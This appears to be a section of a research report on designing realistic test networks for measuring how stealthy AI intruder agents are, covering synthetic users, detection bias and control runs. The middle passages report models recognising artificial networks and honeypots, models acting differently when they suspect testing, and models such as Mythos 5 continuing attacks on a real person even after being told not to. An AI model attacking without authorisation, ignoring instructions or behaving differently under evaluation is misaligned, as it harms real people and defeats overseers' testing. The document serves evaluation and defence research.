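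Real analysts usually start with the alerts that look most serious or unusual, rather than choosing at random. If three of the intruder's ten alerts come from a rule that nothing else on the network sets off, an analyst who looks at the rarest alerts first will catch the intruder even among 5,000 alerts. If all ten are failed logins and employees cause thousands of those, sorting by rarity will not help. The synthetic users therefore have to produce a realistic total number of alerts and also set off the right rules in roughly the right proportions.

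### Which way does each fault push the score?

Some faults in a test make an intruder look too visible, and others make it look too stealthy.

| Fault | Effect on the intruder |
|---|---|
| No benign activity, so nearly every alert concerns the intruder | Looks too visible |
| An artifact that marks the attacker's machine, like the unusual TTL values in the DARPA data | Looks too visible |
| Synthetic users with nearly identical habits, so any other behaviour stands out | Looks too visible |
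| Sensors that nobody has tuned to the network | Looks too stealthy |
| Synthetic users who cause implausibly many alerts | Looks too stealthy |
| A defender who overlooks obvious alerts | Looks too stealthy |

Untuned sensors help the intruder because they may have no rule or learned model that covers the attack, or they may raise so many false alarms that nobody finds the real alert.

A test can have both kinds of fault. On a silent network with untuned sensors, for example, the two errors may partly cancel and produce a plausible score, so a plausible score does not show that the test was sound.

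When all the known faults in a test bias the result in the same direction, the evaluator can still draw a conclusion from a result that goes against that bias. If an attentive defender with well-tuned signature detection misses an intruder on a silent network, adding thousands of benign alerts is unlikely to help, so the miss is good evidence of stealth against that kind of detection. Catching the intruder on a silent network is much weaker evidence that it lacks stealth, because the defender had little else to look at. This reasoning assumes that the intruder would behave the same way on a busy network, and it doesn't extend to anomaly detection, which needs benign activity to learn from.

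### Do agents recognise artificial networks?

That assumption may be wrong if the agent realises that the network is artificial. The most detailed evidence comes from *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI's follow-up to its July 2026 incident. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 100 security exercises in which another language model invented the result of every command. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote in its reasoning that the results were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24% of runs, and the other models in under 10%.

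These rates may not apply to emulated networks, where real machines run the commands, because a language model simulating a computer makes mistakes that a real computer would not. In an earlier report on the same kind of test, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) confirmed some of the errors that GPT-6 Astra pointed out, including a bug in a web page's test for human visitors. But GPT-6 Astra also reported errors that did not exist. It called one file fingerprint synthetic for having 63 characters instead of 64, when the fingerprint had 64.

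Models also mistake real things for simulated ones. In the July incident, Mythos 5 treated a real volunteer as part of the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues recreated the situation and asked the model whether the volunteer was real. In 86% of its answers, it cited address lookups recorded on the range as evidence that the volunteer was not. One answer pointed to a machine that contacted GitHub every minute or two, and another mentioned "scripted mail flows". The researchers judged these inferences invalid because the lookups had no known connection to the volunteer. The answers still show that an agent may examine background activity for signs of staging, including regular timing.

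What an agent notices also depends on its instructions. *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) tested whether AI agents could recognise honeypots, decoy systems that defenders set up to attract intruders. Agents identified 19% of the decoys with an ordinary prompt and 97% with one that explained the known signs, although both groups came across those signs about equally often. They wrongly called the real service a decoy 0.7% of the time. The study covers individual decoys, not whole networks, but an evaluator still cannot assume that a network looks real just because an agent never said it looked fake.

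#### Does recognition change what they do?

The evidence is mixed. Mythos 5 resumed its task from a summary of earlier work. Järviniemi and colleagues added up to 16 pieces of information to this summary indicating that the volunteer was a real person outside the exercise. The more they added, the more often the model said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. But with all 16 added, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. It stopped in most runs only when the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, and it still continued in 3 of 25.

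Anthropic found much the same when it investigated a separate incident. Mythos 5 barely changed its behaviour in response to clearer signs that the internet connection was real, until the evidence was unambiguous. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, had recognised that its target was a real company and attacked anyway, but it attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

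Other results suggest that recognition does matter. Järviniemi and colleagues report that models generally don't attack when they suspect their conduct is being tested. Anthropic's newer models suspect this more often than Mythos 5 does, which is relevant to the dispute over why they behave better. Souly and colleagues think GPT-6 Astra may have made some of its attacks because it was aware of the simulation, but they call the effect of this awareness an open question. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews earlier experiments, in which the effects of such awareness differed in size and direction between models and were sometimes very small.

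All these studies measured whether a model would attack rather than how quietly it worked, so their implications for a stealth score have to be inferred. An agent that thinks nobody is watching has little reason to be careful, so it may be easier to detect than it would be in a real office. An agent that suspects its conduct is being tested may do less, set off fewer alerts and so look stealthier. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026) points out that an agent can use signs of deception to reconsider whether a machine is worth attacking, and that would also change the number of alerts.

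Asking the agent afterwards whether it thought the network was real is easy, but Mythos 5's answers were a poor guide to its actions. A better check is to run the agent several times with synthetic users and several times without, and compare the commands it issues. If the commands are similar, the background has probably not changed the agent's behaviour, and any difference in detection comes from the other alerts. If they differ, the evaluator knows that the runs without synthetic users tested a different kind of behaviour.

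### Control runs

The DARPA evaluations suggest several further checks. Most need only the network, sensors and synthetic users that a good test would have anyway.

To check for artifacts like those of Lincoln's dedicated attack machine, the evaluator can have a synthetic user browse, send mail and open files from the intruder's machine and address. If the sensors raise 40 alerts during an intrusion and 30 during an equal period of office work from that machine, only about ten of the 40 reflect anything the intruder did.

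Whether the other 30 are artifacts depends on what the test represents. If the intruder is an outsider who connects a strange laptop to the network, the laptop is a fair clue. If the intruder has taken over an accountant's workstation, that workstation should look like all the others. The evaluator needs to decide which case applies before seeing the results.

**The tests should include runs with users only.** These runs show how many false alarms the sensors raise and how often the defender reports an intruder who isn't there. If an AI defender reports an intrusion in seven of ten runs with an intruder and in six of ten without one, its reports hardly depend on whether an intruder is present. The test setup must not reveal to the defender which kind of run it is in.

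Tests of decoys need a similar control. *Optional Traps* (2026) compares a network with improved security and decoys to one with the same improved security but no decoys. Without the second network, researchers might credit the decoys with stopping intruders that stronger passwords had kept out. According to the paper, few studies of deception include this comparison.

**Removing suspect fields.** An evaluator can rerun a detector without source addresses, exact times or any other field the test network might have distorted. Mahoney and Chan did this with the TTL field. If detections drop sharply, the result depended on the removed field. That field may be an artifact or a real clue, such as a login at three in the morning, so the evaluator still has to investigate it.

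**The test should use background activity that the detector has not seen.** If the same few user models produce both the training data and the test data, the detector may learn only those models. The evaluator should hold back some users, preferably with different jobs and with habits taken from different people. Studies that try to identify the intruder should also test on unseen cases. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) kept some tasks, or some of the software that runs the agent, out of training and tested their classifiers on those.

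A stealth score, like the detection rates in the DARPA evaluations, means little without a limit on false alarms. A usable result would name the detector, the defender, the background activity and the false-alarm limit, for example "caught in 4 of 10 runs by this detector and this analyst, among 300 synthetic office workers, with at most 50 false alarms a day".

How far a stealth score can be trusted also depends on the number of runs. If a defender misses the intruder in all ten runs, the true detection rate could still be as high as 26%, because a rate of 26% would produce ten misses in a row about 5% of the time.

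### Does AI activity stand out against any background?

This work would be unnecessary if AI intruders behaved so differently from people that any reasonable background would be good enough. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) takes a similar view of timing, because autonomous AI can carry out tasks faster than any human workflow could. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) found a consistent rhythm in 400 runs with four models, which typically made their first successful attack after about 30 seconds. In all 20 runs by Balassone and colleagues, the intruders began with the same kinds of scans and password guesses, whichever group they were imitating.

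For intruders this noisy, the argument is largely right. Even among 5,000 false alarms, the 4,157 alerts from one *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* run would make up 45% of the total, and an analyst who reviewed 50 alerts at random would be practically certain to see at least one from the intruder. But most of these agents had no reason to be quiet or no normal activity to blend in with. The 30-second figure comes from a single target and set-up, and the paper warns against treating it as a general property of AI attackers.

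The argument also compares AI with people, although much of the benign activity on a network comes from other software. Backups, monitoring tools and the security team's own scanners run at machine speed and at any hour. Offices now have AI agents too, and *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) describes a detector for those that employees run on their work computers without permission. These agents may break company policy, but they are not intruders, so an intrusion detector that flagged every AI agent would raise a false alarm for each of them.

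Evidence that AI agents leave recognisable traces can also mislead. Pasquini and colleagues identified with about 90% accuracy which of 15 models was behind an attack, and agents still left useful evidence when told to conceal their identity. They collected the traces on honeypots, which have no legitimate users, so the result shows that AI attackers differ from each other but not that they differ from people working in a busy office. The researchers did not analyse raw packets, because their attacking machines and locations varied too little to support general conclusions. That precaution would have prevented many of the false successes on the DARPA data.

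Some apparent signs of AI come from the software that connects a model to a computer. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026), the detector for AI agents in web browsers relied mainly on signs produced by the automation software, such as how rarely the mouse appeared to move and how uniform the clicks were, rather than on the hypothesized rhythm of pausing, thinking and acting. Different automation software could remove those signs without any change to the model. Test agents can also exaggerate the signs. The synthetic agents in *Detecting Shadow AI* constantly showed both of the signals its detector looks for, whereas real agents often show them only intermittently.

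A users-only run can test the argument directly if it includes backups, scanners and permitted AI agents as well as office workers. If a rule based on machine-like timing raises no alerts during that run but still detects an intruder when one is present, the finer details of the background traffic probably matter little for that rule. If the rule flags the nightly backup, the intruder stood out only because the test network had no backups.
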